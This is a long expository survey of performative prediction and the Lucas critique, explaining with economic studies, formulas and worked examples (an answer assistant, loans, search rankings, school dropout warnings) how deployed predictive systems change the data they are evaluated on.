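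The quantities that may be structural are the burden of checking an answer, mostly time, and the harm from using a wrong one. A user who weighs these against how often errors occur may check less when errors become rarer, even though neither the burden nor the harm has changed.

Checking time and the harm from an error are only candidates for what stays fixed, because a release can change them too. More polished answers may take longer to check. If better answers encourage people to ask about medicines instead of film trivia, an error does more harm. Before reusing its old estimates, the company should time users checking the new version's answers and look at what they ask.

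Lucas's method lets an outsider predict how people will respond only if the two "share a common view of the nature of the shocks" that both have to forecast. If a government changes its policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually, and at first may see only more noise. Their behaviour then shifts in ways that nobody can predict from past data. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

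Companies often update an assistant without telling users how its error rate has changed. A user who checks twenty answers would on average find two errors in the old version and one in the new, a difference that is hard to notice. Some users will keep checking as before for months, while others will check less after a week in which they happen to find few errors. We can't predict when each user will change from the effort of checking and the harm errors cause. Publishing the error rate would at least give users and developers the same number to work from, though users might still ignore it.

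### Changes too small to notice

If people adjust only when they notice a new policy, a forecast with b held fixed should work for changes they don't notice. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when this holds. In their model, money growth averages about 3% a year in one regime and about 13% in the other, and people infer the current regime from past money growth. A policy adviser uses a simple model that assumes the low-growth regime will last. The adviser's forecast is wrong to the extent that a policy changes people's beliefs about the regime.

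A small stimulus that lasts a long time can make a forecast less accurate than a large one that ends quickly. Leeper and Zha compared two ways of delivering the same total stimulus. When the central bank added two-thirds of a standard deviation to money growth every month for four years, people's confidence that they were still in the low-growth regime fell from 98% to 4%. The adviser's model put output after four years 3.45 standard deviations above its normal path, but the change in beliefs lowered it by 3.50, so the true effect was about zero. When the bank instead added eight standard deviations in each of the first four months and then stopped, people quickly became almost certain that the regime had changed, but soon returned to their old belief. After four years, the change in beliefs had moved output by only 0.17 standard deviations.

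The size of the gap between the regimes also matters. When Leeper and Zha set the two regimes to resemble American experience, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the long, small push hardly changed beliefs, and the adviser's forecast was nearly right. They also proposed treating the forecast as suspect when the projected effect is about two standard deviations or more from what is normal under the current policy. By this test, many of the interest-rate changes that the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest enough for a simple model to handle.

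This reply applies less well to an assistant's users. The assistant's makers usually want improvements to last, so the improvements are more like the long push than the short one. The warning sign also depends on people starting with a firm belief about the current regime, and Leeper and Zha note that it can mislead when they don't. Someone who has used an assistant for two weeks has no firm belief about its error rate, so even a small change may alter how much they check its answers.

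Economists still use this reply, with limits. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers forecasts in which the central bank surprises people every period. Wang judges them most credible for short periods and moderate changes, and least credible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction, because people will suspect a new regime. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculated the best path for American interest rates from 2006. It needed large surprises several quarters in a row, which made it less plausible that people would go on being surprised.

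The alternative is to forecast the effect of an announced policy. Kitagawa and Martinalli credit Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, and separately Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters, with showing in 2023 how to do this without a full structural model. If researchers can estimate from past data how people reacted to several distinct kinds of policy news, including news about the future, then for a large class of linear models they can combine those reactions to forecast the effect of a new rule. Wang's condition for using this method is that policy affects private behaviour only through the path people expect the policy instrument to follow. For the assistant, the equivalent would be to tell a random group of users that the error rate has changed and measure how the news alone affects their checking.

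### Looking for the instability in real data

The economists whose models Lucas criticised disputed his critique. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the critique as a rule for building models from the critique as an explanation of why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Lawrence Klein, a pioneer of the large models, objected to the assumption that people forecast as well as the available information allows, and wanted to study how they actually form expectations. Klein and others, including Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein, also doubted that changes in people's behaviour explained much of the decade's economic problems.

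Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and, despite the many citations, found "virtually no evidence" that empirically substantiated the critique. They also tested whether the coefficients in an equation for the demand for money in Britain stayed constant while the behaviour of its variables changed, and concluded that the critique did not apply in that case.

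In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) explains how such results could arise even if Lucas was right. There was good evidence that American monetary policy had changed. By one set of estimates, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in 1960–79, and by 1.53 points in 1987–97. Yet simple equations relating output and inflation to their own past values often seemed stable over the whole period.

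Rudebusch simulated an economy in which the critique holds by construction, because people look ahead and know the current policy rule. He generated 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one, using three pairs of rules estimated from American data. He then fitted the simple equations and applied a standard test for a change in their coefficients, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of rule pair and version of the economy. The test would report a change 5% of the time even if nothing had changed. Across the forward-looking versions of the economy, the median rate at which it reported a change was 6%, and the highest rates were 15.8% for the output equation and 13.4% for the inflation equation. The test would therefore usually miss a real shift, even with sixty years of data. The shifts were also small, which suggests that the simple equations would not have misled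 policymakers much.

This result has limits. Rudebusch had to raise the response to inflation in the early rules, because the estimated response made the simulated economy unstable. He also left out changes in the equations' constants, although he calls the effect of a lower inflation target on them an obvious case of the critique. In the Phillips curve example, the change in expected inflation shows up in the constant. The size of the shifts depended heavily on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Jesper Lindé ran a similar simulation in 2001 with a different kind of model and did find significant shifts, though Rudebusch considers that model less realistic. In real data, a new policy can also change the size of the random errors along with the coefficients, and a test that assumes the errors stay the same size may then miss a real change.

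The economists' tests offer more reassurance that a proxy will hold up under small changes than under large ones. They covered policy changes within a historical range, among people who had lived with some version of those policies for decades. An assistant that many people start using within a year is a larger change than any of these.

### When structural quantities move

Parameters that economists call structural, or "deep," can still shift when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, point out that a model built on people's goals and expectations can fail in this way if the economist has misjudged what people want, what limits them, or how they form expectations.

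Estrella and Fuhrer compared two kinds of equation for inflation and output on American data from 1966 to 1997. The forward-looking kind, derived from theories of rational choice, included people's expectations of the future, while the backward-looking kind used only past values. The backward-looking equations explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% in output, while the forward-looking ones fitted worse than a constant would have. Estrella and Fuhrer consider this comparison imperfect because the estimation methods differ. Some forward-looking models were also less stable across changes in monetary policy than the backward-looking ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Lucas's argument. Estrella and Fuhrer note that a model that has stayed stable through past changes may still break down after a future one.

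The models that economists now regard as respecting the critique face similar doubts. Goutsmedt and colleagues mention the Calvo parameter, the fixed chance that a firm gets to change its price in a given period. Critics object that this chance doesn't stay fixed when policy changes. Firms have good reason to revise prices more often when inflation is 20% than when it is 2%.

An older idea may be more useful than a strict division between structural and reduced-form relationships. Long before 1976, Ragnar Frisch used the word "autonomy" for how well a relationship holds when other parts of the economy change. Leeper and Zha cite a similar point by Leonid Hurwicz from 1962, that a model is structural only for a particular class of changes. The fewer assumptions the model makes, the smaller that class is. For example, the time people take to check an answer may be structural for a change in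 the error rate but not for a redesign of the screen. It may not be structural over several years either, if people who rarely check become slower at it.

### Black-box predictors under a new policy

Machine-learning models usually predict from patterns in the data without modelling why people act as they do, so the Lucas critique should apply to them in full. In one well-known case it made little difference. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor families if their children attended school, and tested the payments in a randomised experiment from 1997 to 1999. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin forecast attendance with a structural model of families' decisions about school. Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, applied five machine-learning methods to the same task.

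All five had smaller average errors than the structural model when forecasting one period ahead. Across eight groups of children, the worst error of any machine-learning model was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique mattered very little for this policy. That may be because the payments worked much like extra household income, and families' incomes already varied. In long simulations, the structural model did better, staying within 10 points of the truth while some machine-learning models were off by as much as 30. But Chen attributed this mainly to poor predictions of income and pregnancy, whose errors accumulated, so it is not clear evidence for the critique.

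*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) provides a more direct test using dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which simulate an economy from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms. Xu generated data from these models under one policy and trained five predictors on it, ranging from a simple linear one to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Xu then tested how well they forecast the next period under a policy absent from the training data. An error of 1 is about as large as the variables' normal variation under the old policy. The table gives the range of errors across the five predictors.

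| Change of policy | Trained on the old policy only | Trained on simulated data covering many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Government spends more, for longer | 0.69–2.91 | 0.02–0.30 |
| Higher unemployment benefit | 3.35–5.68 | 0.02–0.36 |
| New carbon tax | 4.56–6.91 | 0.09–0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.90–18.88 | 0.03–0.72 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19–0.21 | 0.06–0.14 |

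The large errors occur when a new policy moves the economy into conditions it has not been in before. A higher benefit, for instance, raises normal unemployment to a level for which the predictors have no data. A stricter central bank keeps the economy within a narrower range, so the predictors still do fairly well even though the rule has changed. This partly explains why Rudebusch and others had trouble finding the instability in historical data, where policies differed but the economy stayed within its usual range.

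Structure alone didn't guarantee good predictions. When Xu replaced the full economic model with a simplified linear version, the simplified version did worse than an ordinary neural network under very large shocks, with errors of about 0.80 against 0.37. The most helpful step was using the full model to generate training data for situations no real economy had been through.

The design favours the structural side, however, because the predictors had to forecast a world that was a structural model. Xu acknowledges that data from a wrong model could be "confidently wrong", and that the wider training data included policies like those in the test. The comparison also lacked equally broad data from a source without economic theory, so the gain may come from breadth alone.

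Nobody has a simulator for the assistant that deserves this much trust. The nearest equivalent to the wider training data would be a trial in which different groups of users work with versions that have different error rates, including rates lower than any released version has had, for long enough that each group comes to expect its own rate.

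## Modelling the response and measuring its strength

A trial of this kind would show how users behave with each version, even if nobody could explain their behaviour. The theory of performative prediction likewise models users' responses without needing to explain them.

### A map from systems to data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues start from the distribution map D, which gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying a system θ. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

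A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the system does on one case z. The performative risk is the system's expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A test before release instead measures the expected loss on D(φ), where φ is the system people were using when the testers collected their data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore split the performative risk into the loss on D(φ) and the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). They call it learning when a company reduces the loss on D(φ) by predicting better, and steering when it pushes people towards behaviour on which the system scores well.

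The question-answering assistant's makers can model the response and measure its strength. They can count a loss of 1 whenever a user rejects an answer, and compare the current version with the two improved versions from the earlier example, one that checks facts and one that polishes its answers.

| Version | Rejected by current users | Rejected after release | Escaped errors after release |
|---|---|---|---|
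| Current (q = 0.10, v = 0.9) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Checks facts (q = 0.08, v = 0.9) | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Polished (q = 0.10, v falls to 0.6) | 9.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The polished version has the lowest performative risk of the three, entirely through steering, but it lets through four times as many errors as the current version. If the loss counted escaped errors instead of rejections, the fact-checking version would have the lowest risk. Performative risk accounts for a shift in the data, but it doesn't correct for a loss that measures the wrong thing.

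### How far the data can move

If D could be any map at all, data from one system would reveal nothing about the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues rule this out by assuming that similar systems bring about similar data. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of systems θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as heaps of earth along a line. W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting the share of earth moved times the distance it travels.

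Suppose four users check an answer for 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds, and after a release the times are 0, 0, 20 and 40. Pairing the times in order gives the smallest total change, with differences of 0, 20, 20 and 20 seconds, and W₁ is their average, 15 seconds. Three users may each have cut their checking by 20 seconds, or the most careful user may have stopped checking while the others carried on as before. Both changes produce the same four times, so W₁ is the same in either case.

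The loan applicants who move from x to x − εθ fit this definition exactly. If ε = 0.4 and the lender doubles the weight from 0.5 to 1, every applicant moves a further 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The ε that measured how easily applicants could change a feature is also the sensitivity of the lender's data.

The size of ε depends on which data the makers look at. Let θ be the amount of polish, from 0 to 1, and suppose full polish lowers the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.6. In the record of whether users accepted or rejected each answer, only 3% of entries change, so ε is 0.03. Among wrong answers alone, ε is 0.3. A team that logs clicks on all answers could conclude that users hardly respond to polish.

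Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much two large neural networks differ, because networks with very different weights can give the same answers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an alternative by Mofakhami and co-authors (2023) that measures the distance between predictions. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge only if ε is below a threshold set by the loss.

### What the map leaves out

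Lucas's b(λ) and the map D(θ) both describe what people do under each possible rule. An economist derives b(λ) from people's goals and expectations and then works out the data, whereas D(θ) gives the data directly. D(θ) can therefore cover applicants who game a score, doctors who withdraw treatment and users who leave, without a theory of why they do so. But because it leaves out people's reasons, nobody can predict from those reasons what an untried system would do. The assumption about ε only limits how much the data under that system can differ from the data under another.

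Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the map does not depend on history, so deploying the same system at two different times produces the same data. The map leaves out announcements and expectations unless θ includes them. In Lucas's tax example, the same 10% credit had a very different effect depending on whether firms expected another one next year. A map from this year's credit to this year's investment would therefore need several values for the same θ. Letting θ stand for the whole rule, including what the government has said about it, could fix this.

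The assumption is reasonable when each person meets the system once or rarely, responds fully before anyone measures the result, and has little to learn from earlier versions. Loan applicants come fairly close. Regular users of an assistant don't, since they bring habits from the previous version. Suppose the polished version would eventually lower their catch rate, v, from 0.9 to 0.6, and they move half of the remaining distance each month. After one month v is 0.75, so a one-month trial would measure only half the effect. If the company withdraws the polished version much later, v recovers only to 0.75 in the first month. The old version's users are then less careful than they were when the company first tested it.

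Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj extended the performative prediction framework in 2022 by letting the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the deployed system. With this extension, researchers have to estimate how fast people adjust as well as how far.

### What past data and a single release can show

No amount of data from before a system acts on anyone can show how people will respond to it. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves this for forecasts in financial markets with a one-line model. The next outcome is

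Y = μ(H) + βA + noise,

where H is the history, A is the action someone takes because of the forecast, such as a trade, and β is the strength of the response. Before deployment A is zero, so the data have the same distribution whatever β is. Once traders use a forecaster f and take action π(H), its expected squared error is the average of (f(H) − μ(H) − βπ(H))², plus the variance of the noise. This does depend on β. Two markets can therefore have identical histories in which the same forecaster will perform very differently.

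Ranking forecasters by their errors on past data can give the wrong order once people act on the forecasts. In Schmitt's example, a bold forecaster predicts that a price will follow a signal fully, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of the movement. On past data, the bold forecaster's squared error is 0.25 and the cautious one's is 0.81. When trading on the forecasts pushes prices the other way, the bold forecaster has the larger error once adoption passes about 0.44. At full adoption, its error is 2.07, compared with 0.42 for the cautious one. Schmitt made up the numbers, but cites evidence that published patterns in stock returns lose predictive power once investors know about them.

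After one release, the company has data from D(θ). Comparing them with earlier data mixes the system's effect with everything else that changed in the meantime. Even so, if the company knows a limit on ε, it can bound the performative risk of systems it hasn't released. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit Jagadeesan and co-authors (2022) with the argument. The loss of a candidate θ′ on its own data can differ from its loss on the current data by at most

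L × ε × ‖θ′ − θ‖,

where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. With L = 1, ε = 0.4 and a distance of 0.5, the margin is 0.2. A candidate with a loss of 0.10 on current data will end up at 0.30 or less. One with a loss of 0.55 will be at 0.35 or more, so the company can reject it without a trial.

ε is hard to determine because it is the largest ratio, over all pairs of systems, of the change in the data to the distance between the systems. Two releases give the ratio for one pair, which is a lower bound on ε. If two versions 0.5 apart produced data that differ by 0.05, ε is at least 0.1. Further releases can raise this bound but not lower it. An upper bound requires an assumption about systems that nobody has tried.

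Logs of past predictions can sometimes help measure how predictions affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work from 2022 that models the outcome using both a person's features and the prediction made about them. This can separate the prediction's effect from that of the features if the predictions were partly random, came in a few categories, or depended on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Categories help because people just above and below a cut-off are almost alike but get different labels. The method may fail if the predictions were a smooth, fixed function of the features, because people with different predictions then always differ in their features too.

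### Comparing versions at random

The most direct way to measure a response is to assign predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before training a model. Each case gets a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, people act on it, and the researchers compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the features of the case, a difference beyond chance means that the prediction itself affects the outcome.

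They also work out how many cases this takes. If the outcome occurs at rate α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, and s = α₀ + α₁, a standard test at the 5% level needs about

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

cases in each group. Telling 30% from 50% takes about 46 cases per group, telling 30% from 35% about 670, and telling 30% from 31% about 16,300. In simulations with up to 10,000 cases per group, they found that differences close to zero remained undetectable. They call such combinations regions of indistinguishability.

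The formula gives too few cases for a reliable test. With that many cases, the expected difference only just reaches the test's threshold, so the test misses a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many cases. The basic test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If a prediction helps half the people by ten points and harms the other half by ten, the two groups being compared look the same on average. The test also requires someone willing to act on random predictions, which a hospital deciding on palliative care could hardly do.

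An assistant's makers can usually give users different versions at random, which is easier to justify. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.85, by the formula, they need about 336 wrong answers per version. At an error rate of one in ten, that means collecting 3,360 answers per version and having someone identify the wrong ones. If the company measures only acceptance, which would rise from 91% to 91.5%, it needs about 24,500 answers per version, and it still can't tell whether users are checking less or the answers have improved. These figures assume that answers are independent, but one user's answers resemble each other, so real trials need more.

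Randomised comparisons can also miss responses that depend on how many people have the system, such as congestion on the suggested route home from the concert. A trial on 1% of drivers would correctly show that the route is faster for them, but that result would not hold after the full release.

### Fitting a model of the response

The company can't try every possible system, so it may want to fit a model of the map from systems to data and use it to predict the data from the systems it hasn't tried. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat this estimation as a separate step with its own error. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a three-step procedure. The company deploys a varied set of systems and records the data from each, fits a formula for how the data depend on the system, and then computes which system would do best if the formula were true. The last step takes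 no more real data.

The formula can have a single unknown. One of Lin and Zrnic's examples assumes that a share β of outcomes follows the prediction and the rest are unchanged. Suppose a model predicts that 100 borrowers will default. Without the prediction 30 of them would have defaulted, but 44 do. Then 30(1 − β) + 100β = 44, so β = 0.2.

Lin and Zrnic show that a wrong model of the response can still be useful. Suppose a forecaster announces a forecast θ between 0 and 1 for a coin that then lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², and the loss is the squared error. The forecaster wrongly assumes that the probability is 0.5 + βθ and estimates β by trying forecasts spread evenly over the range. With plenty of data, the estimate is β = μ + 0.75η. When μ and η are both 0.1, the best forecast under the fitted model is 0.635 and the true best forecast is 0.634. Both have an expected loss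 of 0.240. A forecaster who ignored the forecast's effect on the coin would announce 0.5 and have an expected loss of 0.250.

The procedure's guarantee has a short proof. Let M be the largest error in the formula's estimate of any system's performative risk when the formula is fitted on unlimited data, and let S be the most that limited data can add to that error. Each estimate from the fitted formula is then off by at most M + S. The chosen system's estimated risk is no higher than that of the truly best system. Its true risk can therefore exceed the best system's by at most the sum of the two estimates' errors, so the excess risk is at most 2(M + S).

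More data reduces S but not M. In the coin example M is 0.025, so the loss is guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the best possible, but the whole benefit of modelling the feedback is only 0.01. Although the procedure did far better than its guarantee in that example, a company with real users wouldn't know if its own had. If 5% of people behave in ways the formula doesn't cover, and the loss never exceeds 1, a related bound allows a loss up to 0.20 above the best possible. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds the distance between the recommended system and the best one, provided the risk curves upwards strongly enough around its lowest point.

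The company can instead search without a formula, which avoids M but takes much more data. In Lin and Zrnic's comparison, halving the statistical error takes about four times as much data with a fitted formula. With a search that assumes only a limit on sensitivity, it takes about 2,000 times as much for a system with ten parameters. A rough model of the response is therefore often worth having, provided the company checks the model's predictions against the next release.

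Models of rational applicants from strategic classification are one source of formulas for the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a problem with these models that Jagadeesan and co-authors identified in 2021. If everyone responds perfectly to a cut-off, everyone within reach moves just past it and nobody beyond reach moves. Real populations don't usually show such sharp jumps, and adding some noise to people's responses makes the models' conclusions more robust.

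### Separating the system's effect from other drift

After a system is released, the data may change for reasons unrelated to it. Ordinary drift detectors flag drift regardless of its cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) built a detector for drift that the predictions themselves cause.

CheckerBoard replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern for some or all incoming cases. For example, it predicts class 1 when a feature is below zero and class 0 when it is above, whatever the true class. The pattern flips after a set number of cases. If spammers send more messages like the ones that get through, spam becomes more common in whichever region the pattern currently lets through, and the increase moves when the pattern flips. Seasonal change should not follow the flips. The method compares the first and last cases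 of each period between flips and tests whether the change in density differs between correct and incorrect predictions.

The researchers ran the test on 100,000 generated cases at a time, with 50 repetitions for each setting and a significance level of 0.01. It detected the feedback more often when each period was longer, since the loop had more time to build up, and less often when more of the cases went to the ordinary model. When they built in no feedback, the test still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. They consider this low for a drift detector, but a test at the 0.01 level should raise a false alarm in only about 1% of runs.

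They knew of no public dataset with confirmed drift of this kind, so they also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The method worked there too, though this is weaker evidence than detecting naturally occurring drift. Using the method also introduces errors, since a spam filter that follows a pattern lets real spam through.

### When testers respond differently from everyone else

Even a well-run trial measures only the response of the people in it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how wrong a company can be when it trains or tests a system on a sample of people who react to the system's predictions, then releases it to a population that also reacts. One of their examples is a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

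In the worst case, the testers' behaviour makes the predictions come true and everyone else's makes them fail. The system then looks better in the trial than it should, and does worse after release than if nobody had reacted. Rodemann and colleagues give bounds that cover this case. The bounds assume limits on how strongly people respond but no theory of why they respond, and they allow the data to depend on the past as well as on the current system.

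The main quantity a company has to observe is the response rate m/n, the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. As a simplified example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 testers change their route and that each trip's prediction is either right or wrong. Those 100 could make the measured error rate up to 10 points too low. If the same share of the population responds in the opposite way, its error rate could be up to 10 points higher than without a response. The trial could then underestimate the population's error rate by up to 20 points, not counting sampling error. If only 10 testers had responded, the maximum would be 2 points.

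The more a system changes people's lives, the less its makers can conclude from the data about how well it predicts. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, for a model that predicts who will be unemployed for a long time so that job centres can offer those people training. As the centres assign more people to training, the bound on the gap between sample and population widens.

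These are worst cases, and testers and the public will seldom respond in opposite directions. The bounds are most useful when small, because a low response rate limits the error whichever way people respond.

### Performative power, and an experiment on search engines

The sensitivity ε measures movement in the data per unit of change in a system. A regulator, or a company preparing a release, may want to know the total effect that a firm could have. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, define this as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by any of the actions open to it:

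P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is user u's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between the two. The average is over each user's own change, so if two users exchanged their habits, P would count both changes, while W₁ would be zero because the overall distribution would be the same.

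Power depends on the alternatives people have. In the simple market model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. An assistant that employees must use at work can therefore probably change their behaviour more than one they could replace with a rival.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power for online search. They built a browser extension that could alter Google and Bing result pages before users saw them. For each search, it randomly either left the page unchanged or made one of up to six changes, such as swapping the top two results or hiding advertisements. The 85 participants used it in their everyday browsing between September 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

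Moving the first Google result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On the 3.2% of pages with a box of shopping results, adding boxes and advertisements and moving the first result down one place together cut its clicks by 66%. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they don't represent all users, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain.

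Since P is a maximum over all the firm's possible actions, measuring any one action gives only a lower bound on P. Extending the estimate from single searches to the whole firm also assumes that a change to one search doesn't affect what people do in others, which is partly why the researchers kept their changes small. The Commission had to abandon its own experiment on Bing after a week because the results became so much worse.

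Clicks are a common proxy for relevance, and in every arrangement the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A company that ranked pages by clicks would find support for whichever order it had already chosen. The clicks still contained some information about relevance, since Google's original first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there. Measuring this required randomly reordering the results, because the ordinary click log can't separate relevance from position.

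### When the measured response is small

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a warning system that predicted which pupils would fail to finish high school on time, so that schools could help them. If the help worked, a high-risk label should have been self-negating. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk by comparing their score, with a small margin for error, to 0.785. Pupils very close to a cut-off were nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably due to the label.

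| Change of label | Pupils near the line | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The data are consistent with no response and with a substantial one. An effect of 4.8 points would be about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. To detect an effect of that size 80% of the time, the study would have needed roughly four times as many pupils near the line. It could also detect only differences between labels, so it would miss the effect if the system led schools to pay more attention to every pupil.

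A company that checked only the accuracy of the scores could have drawn a different conclusion, because the scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. For example, white pupils with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help would produce errors in this direction, but this 45-point gap is far larger than anything the comparison found near the line. Most of it probably has other causes, such as models trained on pupils from years earlier.

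The response may have been weak because little happened after a prediction. The state's education department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools got no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Earlier randomised trials of similar systems also found little effect. In one trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, while suspensions and low grades did not change.

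A small response is reassuring about a proxy's accuracy. The Wisconsin scores still ranked pupils well. Of the pupils labelled low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with under 70% of those labelled high-risk. But the small response also counts against the system's usefulness, since its purpose was to change what happened to the pupils. If Wisconsin had given schools the money and instructions to act on every high-risk label, the response might have grown, and the old measurements of accuracy would no longer have been a good guide.

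A search engine changes what people see, and they click within seconds, whereas a warning about a pupil works only if a counsellor reads it and the school has help to offer. The question-answering assistant is closer to the search engine, because its users see the answer directly and decide on the spot whether to check it. A small effect in Wisconsin is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's users will respond only slightly.

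Schmitt's work shows when a team can safely ignore the response. The gap between a forecaster's error on past data and its error in use is at most L × κ × a, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome, κ is the most the outcome can move per unit of action, and a is the average size of the actions people take because of the forecast. The gap can be small because the world hardly reacts (low κ), or only because few people are using the system yet (low a). If a trial involves a fiftieth of the eventual trading, its bound is a fiftieth of the bound for the full release.

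Schmitt therefore recommends reporting performance as a curve plotted against the level of adoption. A navigation company could produce this curve by switching on a new route planner for 5% of drivers in some cities, 50% in others and everyone in a few, then comparing journey times between the cities for all drivers, including those without the app.

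## Testing whether repeated retraining settles

When a release changes the data, a company usually fits a new model to the new data and releases it, which changes the data again. This loop, called repeated retraining, may settle on one system, swing back and forth, or drift without limit. Until it settles, each version runs on data that differ from its training data.

A system θ is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ), the data it brings about, would return the same system. G(θ) is the system with the lowest expected loss on D(θ). Repeated retraining starts from some θ₀ and deploys θ₁ = G(θ₀), then θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. A stable system is a fixed point of this process, where G(θ) = θ. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to check because it concerns only one system. The company can refit the system on the data it brings about and see whether anything changes,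 without knowing how people would respond to any other system, though a system that passes this check can still be a poor one.

The search for fixed points goes back to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied to Morgenstern. Both replies relied on fixed-point theorems, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The argument is simple when the forecast is a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p, and the actual share R(p) depends on it. At p = 0, R(p) − p is zero or more, and at p = 1 it is zero or less. If R has no jumps, R(p) − p must equal zero somewhere in between, and a pollster who published that p would be right. The argument proves that such a p exists but doesn't show how to find it. Repeated retraining is one way to look for it.

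### Retraining a single number

Suppose the company behind the question-answering assistant publishes its error rate every month to help users decide how much to check. It estimates the rate from the share of answers that users reject. The true error rate is 10%, and users check more when the published rate θ is higher, catching a share v = 0.3 + 6θ of the errors. They therefore reject 0.10 × (0.3 + 6θ) = 0.03 + 0.6θ of all answers. If the company first publishes 10%, users reject 9% of answers. When it publishes 9%, they reject 8.4%, and when it publishes 8.4%, they reject 8.04%. The published rate approaches 7.5% instead of the true 10%, because at 7.5% users catch three-quarters of the errors and so reject 7.5% of answers.

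More generally, let the outcome have mean a + bθ and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(y − θ)². The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the mean, so retraining gives

θ(next) = a + bθ.

If b is not 1, the fixed point is θ* = a/(1 − b). Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update rule gives θ(next) − θ* = b(θ − θ*). Each round multiplies the gap θ − θ* by b, so from any starting point other than θ*, the loop converges exactly when b lies strictly between −1 and 1. In the published-rate example, b is 0.6, so the loop converges.

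A negative b means the prediction is self-negating. Suppose an app forecasts θ visitors to a café on Saturday, and people who dislike crowds stay away when the forecast is high, so that the mean number of visitors is 110 − 1.2θ. The fixed point is 50. If the app starts at 60, only 38 people come. The next week it forecasts 38 and 64 people come, and the swings keep getting wider every week.

The app can do better by moving only part of the way towards the new data. If it moves a share s of the way, each round multiplies the error by 1 − s(1 − b). At b = −1.2 and s = ½, the multiplier is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the forecast converges quickly.

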